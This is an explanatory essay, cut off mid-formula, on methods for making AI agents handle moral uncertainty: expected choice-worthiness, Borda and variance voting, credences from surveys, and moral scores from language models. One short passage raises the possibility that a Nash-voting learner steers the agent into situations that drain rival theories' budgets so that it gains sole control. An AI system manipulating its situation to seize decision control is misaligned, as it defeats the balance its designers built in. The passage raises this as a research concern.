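# Building moral uncertainty into AI agents: proposals and experiments, 2017 to 2021

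## The case for machines that are unsure about ethics, and Bogosian's 2017 framework

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, because someone can know exactly what each action would lead to and still not know which to take when moral theories disagree. Around 2000, philosophers began to ask seriously how a person should choose in that situation. Kyle Bogosian asked the same question about machines in "Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines", published in *Minds and Machines* in 2017. He proposed that designers deliberately leave the machine unsure and give it a procedure for acting anyway. The machine-learning researchers Ecoffet and Lehman later trained small simulated agents along these lines in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

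Many of the examples come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for several people on the track. Someone at a switch can divert it to a side track, where it will hit one bystander instead. Utilitarian theories hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, so a utilitarian who simply counts the people harmed diverts the trolley whenever more than one person is on the main track. Deontological theories judge an act by whether it follows certain rules. Many deontologists hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. For them, the harm the person at the switch would cause to the bystander outweighs the harm that person would allow on the main track, so the person should not divert the trolley.

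### Scores, credences and MacAskill's rules

An agent that takes both theories seriously needs two sets of numbers, choice-worthiness and credence. Choice-worthiness is how good or bad an action is according to one theory. Credence is the agent's degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, and the credences sum to 1. The obvious way to combine them is to maximize expected choice-worthiness (MEC). The agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. This is the standard rule for decisions under factual uncertainty, with credence in place of probability and choice-worthiness in place of utility.

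Under Ecoffet and Lehman's scoring, when five people are on the main track, doing nothing gets −5 from utilitarianism and 0 from deontology, while diverting the trolley gets −1 from both. For an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, doing nothing comes to 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3 and diverting comes to 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1, so the agent diverts the trolley.

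But the size of deontology's units is arbitrary. Multiplying all its scores by ten, so that diverting gets −10 and doing nothing stays at 0, does not change the theory. Yet the total for diverting is now −4.6, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Ecoffet and Lehman use this pair of scales and point out that no fact determines which is right, because the utilitarian scores count people harmed, while the deontological ones measure something like how far the agent caused the harm. Theories are incomparable when there is no agreed way to convert between their scores, and MEC has no good way to handle such theories.

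Even when moral theories share a common scale, MEC is open to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory the agent almost entirely disbelieves determines its choice. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. MEC gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, as the deontological theory recommends. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is as open to fanaticism as a rule can be.

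Research on moral uncertainty in machines takes its method for handling incomparable theories from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2014 Oxford thesis sorts theories by how much information their verdicts contain. (The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, covers the same ground.) A cardinal theory specifies how much better one action is than another, while an ordinal theory only ranks them. MacAskill uses MEC for cardinal theories that are comparable and variance voting for those that are not. Variance voting rescales each theory's scores to the same variance, then weights them by credence and adds them. Ordinal theories have no scores to rescale, so MacAskill uses the Borda count, a voting rule that turns positions in a ranking into points.

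Bogosian uses a version of the Borda score that takes the number of options ranked below an action and subtracts the number ranked above it. Suppose that two people instead of one are now on the side track, and that the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, which would harm him but stop the trolley before it reaches anyone else. Suppose also that the agent has only the rankings given by three theories: utilitarianism, a strict deontology that objects to diverting the trolley and even more to pushing the man, and a milder deontology that recommends diverting but ranks pushing last.

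| Theory (credence) | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (0.40) | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Strict deontology (0.35) | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Milder deontology (0.25) | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Credence-weighted total | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Diverting wins, even though only the theory with the least credence ranks it first. An agent that followed only the theory it believed most would have pushed the man.

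That result is attractive, but it depends on a convention. The Borda rule treats the strict deontologist's step from pushing to diverting as equal to the step from diverting to doing nothing, and a ranking alone doesn't justify this. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises the general objection that the Borda rule seems to implicitly turn ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem that also affects variance normalization and is awkward for a machine that makes many decisions in a row. Gustafsson argues that both rules can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

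### Bogosian's argument

Why should a machine need any of this? Bogosian's case rests on moral disagreement. With the help of the restatement by Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, it comes out roughly as follows:

1. People disagree widely about which moral theory is correct, and philosophers have not settled the matter.
2. This disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a moral machine, and their work can turn into a plain ideological conflict.
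3. With so many positions in the field, a judgement that rests on any single theory is, statistically, unlikely to be the right one.
4. So designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality" and have them give some weight to several theories.

The third premise is easy to quantify. In the survey of philosophers that Takeshita and colleagues cite, 32 per cent support consequentialism (the wider family that includes utilitarianism), 31 per cent deontology and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character. If those shares roughly match each theory's chance of being right, a designer who picks the most popular theory still has a 63 per cent chance of being wrong.

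A machine that follows a single theory is "probably wrong" about the theory, but it may still usually do the right thing, because rival theories agree about many actions. All three camps would approve of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids hurting the cat. The premise has force in contested cases, and even there a mixture of theories doesn't guarantee a right answer. The mixture is a hedge, because a mistaken theory with partial influence should usually do less damage than one in sole control. I think this is a good reason for step 4, but a more modest one than "probably wrong" suggests.

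Takeshita and colleagues argue that training a machine on ordinary people's moral judgements instead of moral theories does not solve the problem, because ordinary people also disagree about moral dilemmas and political questions. A machine that learns from their answers will learn either their disagreements or the majority's mistakes.

### The framework

Bogosian describes a machine's choice in terms of the decision-maker, the time, the available actions, the moral theories under consideration and the credence in each theory. A metanormative theory is a rule that uses these to rank the actions by how appropriate they are. Bogosian favours MacAskill's rule, which Takeshita and colleagues set out in four steps.

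The machine first merges all the cardinal theories that are comparable with one another into a single theory *K*. The credence in *K* is the sum of their credences, and its score for an action *a* is their weighted average:

$$CW_K(a) = \frac{\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a)}{\sum_i C(T_i)}$$

If one version of utilitarianism has a credence of 0.3 and scores an action −5, and a comparable version has a credence of 0.1 and scores it −9, the merged theory has a credence of 0.4 and a score of −6. Next, the machine converts each ordinal theory's ranking into Borda scores. It then divides every theory's scores by their standard deviation, σ, so that no theory gains influence merely from large numbers. Finally it adds up the rescaled scores, weighted by credence, and picks the action with the highest total:

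$$CW^E(a) = \sum_i C(T_i)\,\frac{CW_i(a)}{\sigma_i}$$

The result depends heavily on which actions go into the standard deviation. If the machine uses only the options in front of it, then in a choice between two options each theory's scores end up the same distance apart, and the side with more total credence always wins. A machine with a credence of 0.6 in deontology and 0.4 in utilitarianism would leave the trolley's switch alone whether two people stood on the main track or two million. Bogosian avoids this by taking the deviation over a representative "general set" of actions, so that a theory's scores still reflect how much the choice matters to it. But someone has to decide what belongs in the general set. Takeshita and colleagues found this too difficult and used the available options instead, which brings back the original problem.

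Rescaling handles the firefighting robot case if the robot's two theories are incomparable. Over the two rooms alone, a credence of 0.99 then beats a credence of 0.01, and the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues would not accept this repair, because the large numbers in their example express how strong the obligation is, and they deny that a designer can simply normalize such differences away. The repair also doesn't apply to comparable theories, which Bogosian's procedure merges by plain MEC before any rescaling. Szabo and colleagues also cite Bogosian for the view that maximin, a rival rule, is inferior to MEC. Maximin picks the action whose worst score from any theory is least bad. It ignores credences, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 can decide this case too.

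Bogosian claims that the framework "efficiently resolves common obstacles" to putting moral philosophy into machines. It does remove one technical obstacle, since rankings and scores on unrelated scales can now enter the same sum. It also makes cooperation easier, because a utilitarian engineer and a deontological policymaker can work on the same machine without either converting the other. But they still have to agree on the credences, and may disagree about those for the same reasons as before. Bogosian addresses this worry about an endless regress of disagreement. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the special issue in which the paper appeared, write in *Minds and Machines Special Edition* that Bogosian's reply is that some errors will occur but there is no alternative.

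The editors see a familiar option in keeping a human in the loop, but whether this helps depends on the machine's job. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, observes that never letting machines decide contested moral matters would mean giving up most of their potential benefits, including speed. The human also faces the same disagreement among moral theories and has no procedure for handling it.

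### Uncertainty or political compromise

A deeper doubt about step 4 is that disagreement does not always call for uncertainty. Robinson gives two examples. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. One of them is right, and their opinions are evidence about which. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken, and they need a fair compromise. The question is whether moral disagreement is more like the first case or the second.

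Robinson quotes a passage in which Bogosian supposes that one moral theory is correct, admits that nobody is sure which, and lets the verdicts of several theories count. Bogosian assumes this uncertainty in the passage rather than arguing for it, and Boddington and colleagues warn that many moral theorists will hotly contest the assumption. They suspect that a procedure for choosing between moral theories belongs to politics rather than morality, since the task in politics is to adjudicate between the people who advocate them. They add that the mathematical style of the approach suits consequentialists, who are more willing than absolutists to trade one consideration against another.

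Bogosian's premise that a single moral theory is probably wrong makes sense only if some theory could be right. The premise about cooperation would hold even if there were no moral truth, because engineers and policymakers who can't agree would still need terms that all of them can accept, and a compromise would supply those.

Later researchers have often used the framework politically, to combine the values of different people. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat a credence as the proportion of people who endorse a theory, and they list Bogosian's paper among work that aggregates the values of different groups in society. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* applies Borda voting to data from the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey of preferences about what self-driving cars should do in a crash. This is possible because the calculation is the same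 whether a weight of 0.4 stands for a probability or a share of the population.

The choice matters when the designer sets the weights. If 90 per cent of a town holds a view for bad reasons, a designer seeking a compromise gives that view a weight of 0.9, while one seeking the truth should give it less. Robinson compares moral theory with physics, where a popular vote would probably produce an inaccurate "folk physics". An advantage of compromise is that it doesn't require anyone to believe in moral facts, and many people don't. Robinson doubts that this is decisive, partly because people who disagree about morality may also disagree about how to handle their disagreement.

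A compromise also leaves the designer with hard moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that pooling people's preferences only relocates those choices, because someone must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and which voting rule to use. This seems right, and it weakens the case for treating compromise as neutral. Bogosian is left with a sound argument against building a machine on one theory, but no comparable argument for choosing moral uncertainty over compromise.

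### A framework without an algorithm?

Bogosian describes the proposal as a "computational framework". Ecoffet and Lehman credit the paper with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI but say it "does not provide concrete algorithms or experiments". Even so, the four steps are definite enough to run. Takeshita and colleagues ran a version of them in 2023 on the outputs of three language models that they had trained on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical judgement.

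The steps, however, start from a complete list of actions with a score or rank for each, which a robot does not have. Ecoffet and Lehman note that MacAskill's theories rank "options" that correspond to whole possible worlds, whereas a learning agent takes a series of small actions, each of which affects the moral choices it faces later. Even with models that judged single sentences, Takeshita and colleagues had to decide how to use the outputs. Their deontology model gave the probability that an action was permissible, which could be treated as a score or used only to rank the actions.

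## Giving the machine theories, scores and credences

The implementer of Bogosian's procedure must first supply its actions, theories, scores and credences. Scoring already involves moral decisions. Baum and Slavkovik describe a content-moderation program that has to decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child, documents the horrors of war and portrays a private individual who is still alive. Before the program can score its two options, someone must decide which of these facts matter morally and how much.

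A credence looks easier to supply, since each theory needs only one number. The designer can write down a personal degree of belief, take the number from a survey, or infer it from people's choices. Bogosian suggested, among other options, using the share of philosophers who endorse the theory. But only the designer's number is a belief about which theory is true. A survey share bears on the truth only if people's opinions are good evidence, and choices are even less direct evidence, because people don't always choose what they think is right.

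### Degrees of belief and shares of a population

Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution to moral disagreement. An epistemic solution treats the disagreement as evidence, a compromise solution looks for fair terms, and a moral solution applies some theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what.

In one of Robinson's examples, Emma thinks that people who can afford holidays have a strong obligation to give the money to charity instead, and Fred thinks there is no such obligation. An epistemic machine might give each view a credence of 0.5. If failing a real obligation would be very bad and donating needlessly only mildly bad, MEC recommends donating. A machine that seeks a compromise also starts with 0.5 for each view, but its numbers represent Emma's and Fred's equal claims. It might suggest giving away half the money.

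Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest of the three. A designer who picks a theory has no answer to people who reject it, and a designer who looks for principles that everybody accepts will find only a few. Robinson would choose between the other two by moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how bad that would be. That risk depends heavily on the quality of the machine's information. A machine that infers people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases may take a larger moral risk than one that consults moral philosophers, whichever kind of solution each uses.

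People can also disagree about which kind of solution is right, and that disagreement has to be resolved too. A machine could treat it as evidence, conclude that compromise is the right method, and then use a vote to settle the original question. But the designer still has to choose a starting rule. Robinson's advice to minimize moral risk helps less here than it seems to, because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

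### Estimating credences from transport choices

Robinson classifies the work of Bogosian, Ecoffet and Lehman as epistemic solutions, along with a Dutch study that fits that category less well. In that study, *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) keep the formula for expected choice-worthiness but redefine a theory's credence as the share of the population that adheres to it. They estimate the shares and the scores together from people's choices.

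The data came from a 2017 experiment with 99 regular car commuters, a roughly representative sample of that group in the Netherlands. Each of them considered 16 proposed transport policies and supported or opposed each one, which gave 1,584 choices. A policy would raise or lower four things:

- vehicle tax, by 300 euros a year
- commuting time, by 20 minutes a working day
- serious traffic injuries, by 100 a year
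- traffic deaths, by 5 a year

The 16 policies cover every combination. One has lower tax and a faster commute, but also 100 more serious injuries and 5 more deaths.

To get from choices to values, Martinho and colleagues assume that a person's utility for a policy is a weighted sum of its consequences plus a random element. Under the usual assumption about that random element, the probability of choosing option *a* is

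$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_j e^{V(a_j)}}$$

where *V* is the weighted sum. An ordinary choice model finds the single set of weights that makes the observed choices most likely. A latent class model allows for several groups with different weights. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group, hence "latent". If *P(t)* is the share of group *t*, the probability of a choice becomes

$$P(a) = \sum_t P(t)\,P_t(a)$$

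and the computer searches for the shares and weights that fit best together. The shares then serve as credences, and each group's weights play the part of a moral theory.

The analyst still chooses the number of groups. Martinho and colleagues used a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and it favoured four or more groups. They chose three because more would be hard to interpret and a fourth improved the fit only modestly. The table gives the weights they found and two further rows derived from their published utilities. A more negative number means a stronger dislike of an increase.

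| Group | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| Average, weighted by share | | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.43 | −1.07 |
| Single-group model | 100% | −0.98 | −0.52 | −1.11 | −0.79 |

For the Financially-driven group, only the tax weight is statistically significant. The groups differ sharply over trade-offs. The policy that saves money and time but increases deaths ranks fifth of the 16 policies for the Efficient group, seventh for the Financially-driven group and thirteenth for the Want-it-all group.

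Martinho and colleagues then imagined two machines that choose policies for society. The "morally certain" machine uses the single-group model, and the "morally uncertain" one uses the average of the three groups. The two machines ranked the 16 original policies identically. When the researchers generated 5,000 random pairs of policies with intermediate consequences, the machines chose differently in 85 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The paper describes three of these 85 pairs in detail, and in each the certain machine chooses the faster policy, while the uncertain machine chooses a safer one that is slower, more expensive or both.

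The machines rarely disagree because their weights are nearly proportional, as the last two rows of the table show. Each group's score is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, so the average of the groups is also a weighted sum. The uncertain machine gives slightly more weight to deaths and slightly less to time than the single-group model does. Both machines are averages of the same 99 people, and neither follows one moral theory. The 85 cases are therefore weak evidence of how a machine that hedges between theories would differ from one committed to a single theory, such as utilitarianism.

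The groups' utilities are also on different scales. The model measures utility relative to the random element in people's choices and fixes the size of that element, so a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger weights and more influence on the average. Bogosian's rescaling step is meant to handle scores on different scales, but Martinho and colleagues use only the framework's core weighted sum and leave its extensions to later work.

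They argue that the uncertain machine should generally prevail when the two disagree, partly because a model with three groups explains the choices better than a model with one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. That is a good reason to think the model describes commuters well, but not to think the machine's choices are morally better. A share of 14 per cent for people who care only about car tax makes sense as a weight in a political compromise, but not as a credence of 0.14 that morality is about car tax.

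### Starting from the theories instead

Another approach is to define the theories first and count how often people's choices agree with them. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* does this with Moral Machine data from the 51,122 respondents who answered all 13 of their dilemmas about a self-driving car with failing brakes. Three of its six principles are utilitarian: save the most lives, including animals; save the most human lives; and save the most years of human life. The other three are deontological: sacrifice the passengers rather than involve pedestrians; do the same, but never swerve when sacrificing the passengers is impossible; and spare pedestrians who are crossing legally.

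A respondent's credence in a principle is the percentage of their choices that clearly fit it. The average credences determine how many delegates each principle gets in an imaginary parliament of 100. In the Borda vote, each delegate gives each option 1, 0 or −1 points, using 0 when their principle has no clear verdict. The study compares this vote with a simple majority and with "my favourite theory", under which the largest group of delegates decides alone. It counts how many of the six principles each decision respects or violates.

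Borda voting did well on average, but the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six. The study does not conclude that Borda voting is better than the other methods. Its main conclusion is that the outcome depends heavily on how the principles are formulated.

The definitions of the principles affect the outcome. The years-of-life principle assumes that children are 10, seniors are 60 and everybody lives to 85, so it favors saving one child (75 years) over two seniors (50 years in total). The principle of saving the most human lives favors the seniors. With three seniors, the years are equal and the years-of-life principle abstains, but if life expectancy were 86, it would favor the seniors. The list of principles matters as well. A choice that saves more people often satisfies several utilitarian principles at once, so a designer who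 adds another version of utilitarianism gives utilitarians more delegates even if nobody's moral views have changed. Virtue ethics gets no delegates because the researchers found it too hard to formalize.

### Objectives without a complete ranking

Both studies assume that each theory can at least rank the options. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that for some high-stakes decisions no acceptable complete ranking exists. The argument builds on results in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that certain sets of plausible conditions can't all be met at once. One such condition is that a huge population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller, very happy one. Together the conditions form a cycle, in which A must be at least as good as B, B at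 least as good as C, and C better than A. Weighting the theories doesn't help, since a weighted total is still a complete ranking and must violate at least one of the conditions.

Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the objective in one of two forms. One is a partial order, which lets the machine prefer one outcome, judge the two equal, or treat them as impossible to compare. Eckersley proves that under a partial order, at least two links of the cycle must be uncertain. If only one were, the definite links would connect the same two outcomes and settle the comparison.

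The other form is a probability distribution over complete rankings, so that the machine might be 70 per cent sure that A is better than B. Here too some uncertainty is unavoidable. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link. If the cycle has *n* + 1 links and *pᵢ* is the probability that link *i* fails, then

$$\sum_i p_i \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \max_i p_i \ge \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With four links, at least one of the conditions has a 25 per cent chance or more of failing.

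A machine with a partial order may find that no action is best. Eckersley lists its options in that case: do nothing, ask a human, pick at random, search for an action that is clearly preferable, treat the uncertain options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. None of these is ideal, and doing nothing can be the worst choice in an emergency. A machine with probabilities has more options. It can draw at random from the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, or take the one most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next highest by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

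This avoids MEC's problem with arbitrary units, because the machine never adds up scores. But it also discards information about how much is at stake. The machine treats a 30 per cent chance that B is slightly better the same as a 30 per cent chance that A is a catastrophe, and most people would want a cautious machine to distinguish between them.

### Scores from language models

Researchers have since used language models to produce the scores. Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a mid-sized language model, on ETHICS, a public collection of moral examples. The utilitarian copy outputs the score directly. The deontological copy outputs the probability that an action is permissible. The virtue ethics copy picks the most likely of 695 character traits for someone who acts that way, and the score is how positive or negative the word for that trait is. Takeshita and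 colleagues gave the theories equal credences, citing the roughly even split among philosophers.

They tested the combination on short descriptions of everyday actions that people had labelled as right or wrong. MEC matched the labels 82.3 per cent of the time, against 76.5 for the utilitarian model alone, 71.5 for the deontological one and 77.1 for the virtue ethics one. They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the outputs for 16 pairs of actions. The students agreed with MEC on 14 pairs and with Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, on 13. Two of the three thought neither system would help a non-expert, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

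The gain from combining is real, but it doesn't show that MEC handles moral uncertainty well, because pooling several imperfect classifiers often raises accuracy, whatever they classify. Takeshita and colleagues also turned to moral theories because common sense may be wrong, yet they measured success by agreement with common sense. The test contained no real dilemmas, which is where the theories disagree. The training examples are also only loosely utilitarian, because the crowdworkers who made them rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

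Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a general-purpose model instead and turn its scores into a training signal. Their agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. An agent first learns its ordinary task. After that, GPT-4o-mini receives a text description of each situation and rates the possible actions from five moral outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. The method merges the ratings into one number per action, *f(B)*, and trains the agent further on the reward

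$$r = f(B) - \lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term penalizes the agent for departing from its original policy, its initial rule for choosing actions, so that it continues to perform its task.

In one task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should soothe five crying babies along the way without waking six sleeping ones. The robot learned to do this almost perfectly from the language model's feedback, though it did even better with a reward the researchers wrote by hand. GPT-4o-mini's responses sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, stated that waking it would be wrong, and still recommended going right because the milk was in that direction, even when going up would have brought the robot just as close.

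In the other task, the agent drives on a five-lane road and should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. An agent with a handwritten reward of 400 points per grandmother and 20 for staying in lane rescued many grandmothers but crashed and swerved too often. A comparison agent that learned from simulated human feedback rescued about 10 and had around 4 collisions. The agent that learned from the five outlooks rescued more than the comparison agent but fewer than the one with the handwritten reward, and it balanced its goals better. It still collided more often than an agent with no moral training.

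Dubey and colleagues present this as a way to handle moral uncertainty, but their method contains no credences in the usual sense. It borrows a technique for merging readings from several sensors, which gives less weight to a reading that conflicts with the rest. This is sensible for thermometers, since the odd one out is probably broken, but a moral outlook that disagrees with four others may be the only one that accounts for what is wrong with an action. The five outlooks also share one underlying model, so a mistake about where the sleeping baby is can affect all of them.

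### Credences that change with the situation

All of these methods set the weights without regard to how well each theory can be applied in the situation at hand. Szabo and Modgil argue that a machine should adjust its credences to the context. Their robot, FROBO, is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade and has time to save the contents of only one room. The left room holds scarce insulin that could keep many diabetics alive if the blockade lasts, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. FROBO has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 0.4 in deontology, which favours saving the patient. But the utilitarian verdict on the left room depends on whether the blockade will last, and FROBO has neither the time nor the computing power to forecast that well.

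Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room and propose two ways to use it. FROBO can multiply utilitarianism's credence of 0.6 by this reliability, which gives 0.06 against 0.4 for deontology, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to sum to 1. Or it can take the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.1 against 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because both theories are reliable there.

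In the example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, and under deontology they score 0 and 3. With the smaller-number rule, the totals are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO saves the patient. It would also do so with the original credences, which give totals of 0.6 and 1.2. The adjustment would change the decision if the right room scored 1 under deontology, because the left room's total would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 while the right room's stayed at 0.4.

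Other features of a situation could also shift credences. Rules deserve less trust in cases that their authors didn't foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. An option that nobody considered in the original survey can make an act that looked like a duty heroic but not required.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the machine may reject an option that scores highest under every one of its theories, because its credences can differ from one action to another. In their illustration, one version of utilitarianism gives the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0, and another gives them 4 and 3, so the left room scores higher under both. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two versions for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, and FROBO goes right. Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a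 variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

A simpler diagnosis is that the adjustment belongs in the scores rather than the credences. A slow processor makes FROBO less sure what will happen to the insulin, which is uncertainty about facts. It doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true or change how many people believe in it. If FROBO discounts the expected benefit of saving the insulin and leaves its credences alone, it still takes its own limits into account, and it always chooses an option that all its theories prefer.

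Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, describes their intended values in prose, without assigning credences or scores to moral theories. Anthropic asks Claude to remain uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, which is close to Bogosian's aim, but leaves the weighing to Claude's judgement.

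## Combining the theories' verdicts and training the agent

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a robot may have to take hundreds of actions to save a person's life, such as turning one joint of its arm by three degrees. Hardly any of these actions is good or bad in itself, so a moral theory has to judge each one by what it leads to.

### One scoring function per theory

The standard model for learning in small steps is the Markov decision process. The agent takes an action *a* in state *s* and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function scores each step, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the reward function with a separate choice-worthiness function, $W_i(s,a,s')$, for each theory *i*. The designer also fixes a credence $C_i$ for each theory in advance. They treat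 every theory as cardinal, since Borda scores can turn a ranking into numbers, and, like MacAskill, they first merge comparable theories by MEC.

Each theory also needs a score that covers what happens after the current step. This is its Q-value:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \gamma_i^k\, W_i(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1}) \,\middle|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later consequences count. It can differ between theories, because some may give the future more weight than others, but it is 1 in all the experiments. The policy π in the formula is the one the agent follows, a compromise that may not match what any single theory would recommend. A theory's score for an action therefore depends on how much influence the other theories will have later.

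### Adding up the scores

MEC is easy to build into this model. The designer puts a single reward back in,

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

and trains the agent with any ordinary algorithm. Ecoffet and Lehman tried this on a gridworld version of the classic trolley problem, in which the agent can step onto a switch before the trolley reaches the fork. They varied the number of people on the main track and the agent's credence in deontology, and ran the test with both scales for deontology, on which switching gets −1 or −10.

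Calculations from the paper's preference table show how much the scale matters when ten people are on the track. If *d* is the credence in deontology, then on the first scale switching totals −1 and doing nothing totals −10(1 − *d*), so the agent switches when *d* is below 90 per cent. On the second scale, switching totals −1 − 9*d* and the total for doing nothing is unchanged, so the agent switches only when *d* is below 9/19, or about 47 per cent.

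### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle they call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They formalize this by giving every theory the same voting budget and the same rule for how much of the budget each vote uses, then multiplying the theory's votes by its credence.

Nash voting turns the principle into an algorithm. Each theory has its own learner, which receives the current state and outputs a number for every available action, positive for a vote in favour and negative for a vote against. Voting uses up the learner's budget, and larger votes use more of it. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. If a learner's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the program scales them down to fit, which leaves the learner with no influence for the rest of the episode.

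Ecoffet and Lehman give a small example in which the cost is the sum of the votes' sizes, ignoring their signs:

| Theory (credence) | Do nothing | Switch | Cost | Budget before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (0.2) | +1 | −2 | 3 | 3.5 → 0.5 |
| Theory 2 (0.8) | −0.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 2.1 → 0.6 |
| Credence-weighted total | −0.2 | +0.4 | | |

The agent switches, and both learners go into the next decision with little left to spend.

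The learners use reinforcement learning to learn how to vote. Each tries to maximize its own theory's total choice-worthiness while the others do the same, so they compete for control of one agent. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better by changing only its own votes. Training often failed to converge. It was more stable with the cost in the table than with the quadratic cost that economists generally prefer, under which doubling the size of a vote quadruples its cost.

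Ecoffet and Lehman scale each theory's votes by its credence, rather than its budget, because when costs are quadratic, scaling budgets means that splitting deontology into two nearly identical theories can reverse the outcome. Suppose a vote of size *v* costs *v*², and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, the largest possible votes are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If deontology is split into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, each can cast a vote of √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and together they reach 0.89 and win, though the agent's moral beliefs are the same as before. Scaling the votes gives totals of 0.6 and 0.4 with or without the split. The two schemes are equivalent under the linear cost that Ecoffet and Lehman used in their main experiments, so the choice matters only if a designer returns to quadratic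 costs.

More worryingly, a learner competing for control might steer the agent into situations where the other theories have a lot at stake, so that their learners exhaust their budgets and leave the first learner in control. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this danger but did not investigate it.

### Variance voting

In tests, Nash voting sometimes failed to reflect how much was at stake and missed obvious compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the insensitivity to stakes to vote budgets that end with the episode, since there is no reason to save votes at the last decision. They attribute the missed compromises to tactical voting, in which a learner exploits what it knows about its particular opponents. Unlike tactical voting by humans, this can be prevented, because a designer who has written down the theories' scores can compute honest votes from them.

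Variance voting does this. In each state with *k* available actions, the agent takes the theory's average Q-value,

$$\mu_i(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_a Q_i(s,a)$$

and the theory's vote for an action is the distance from that average, divided by a measure of how widely its Q-values usually spread:

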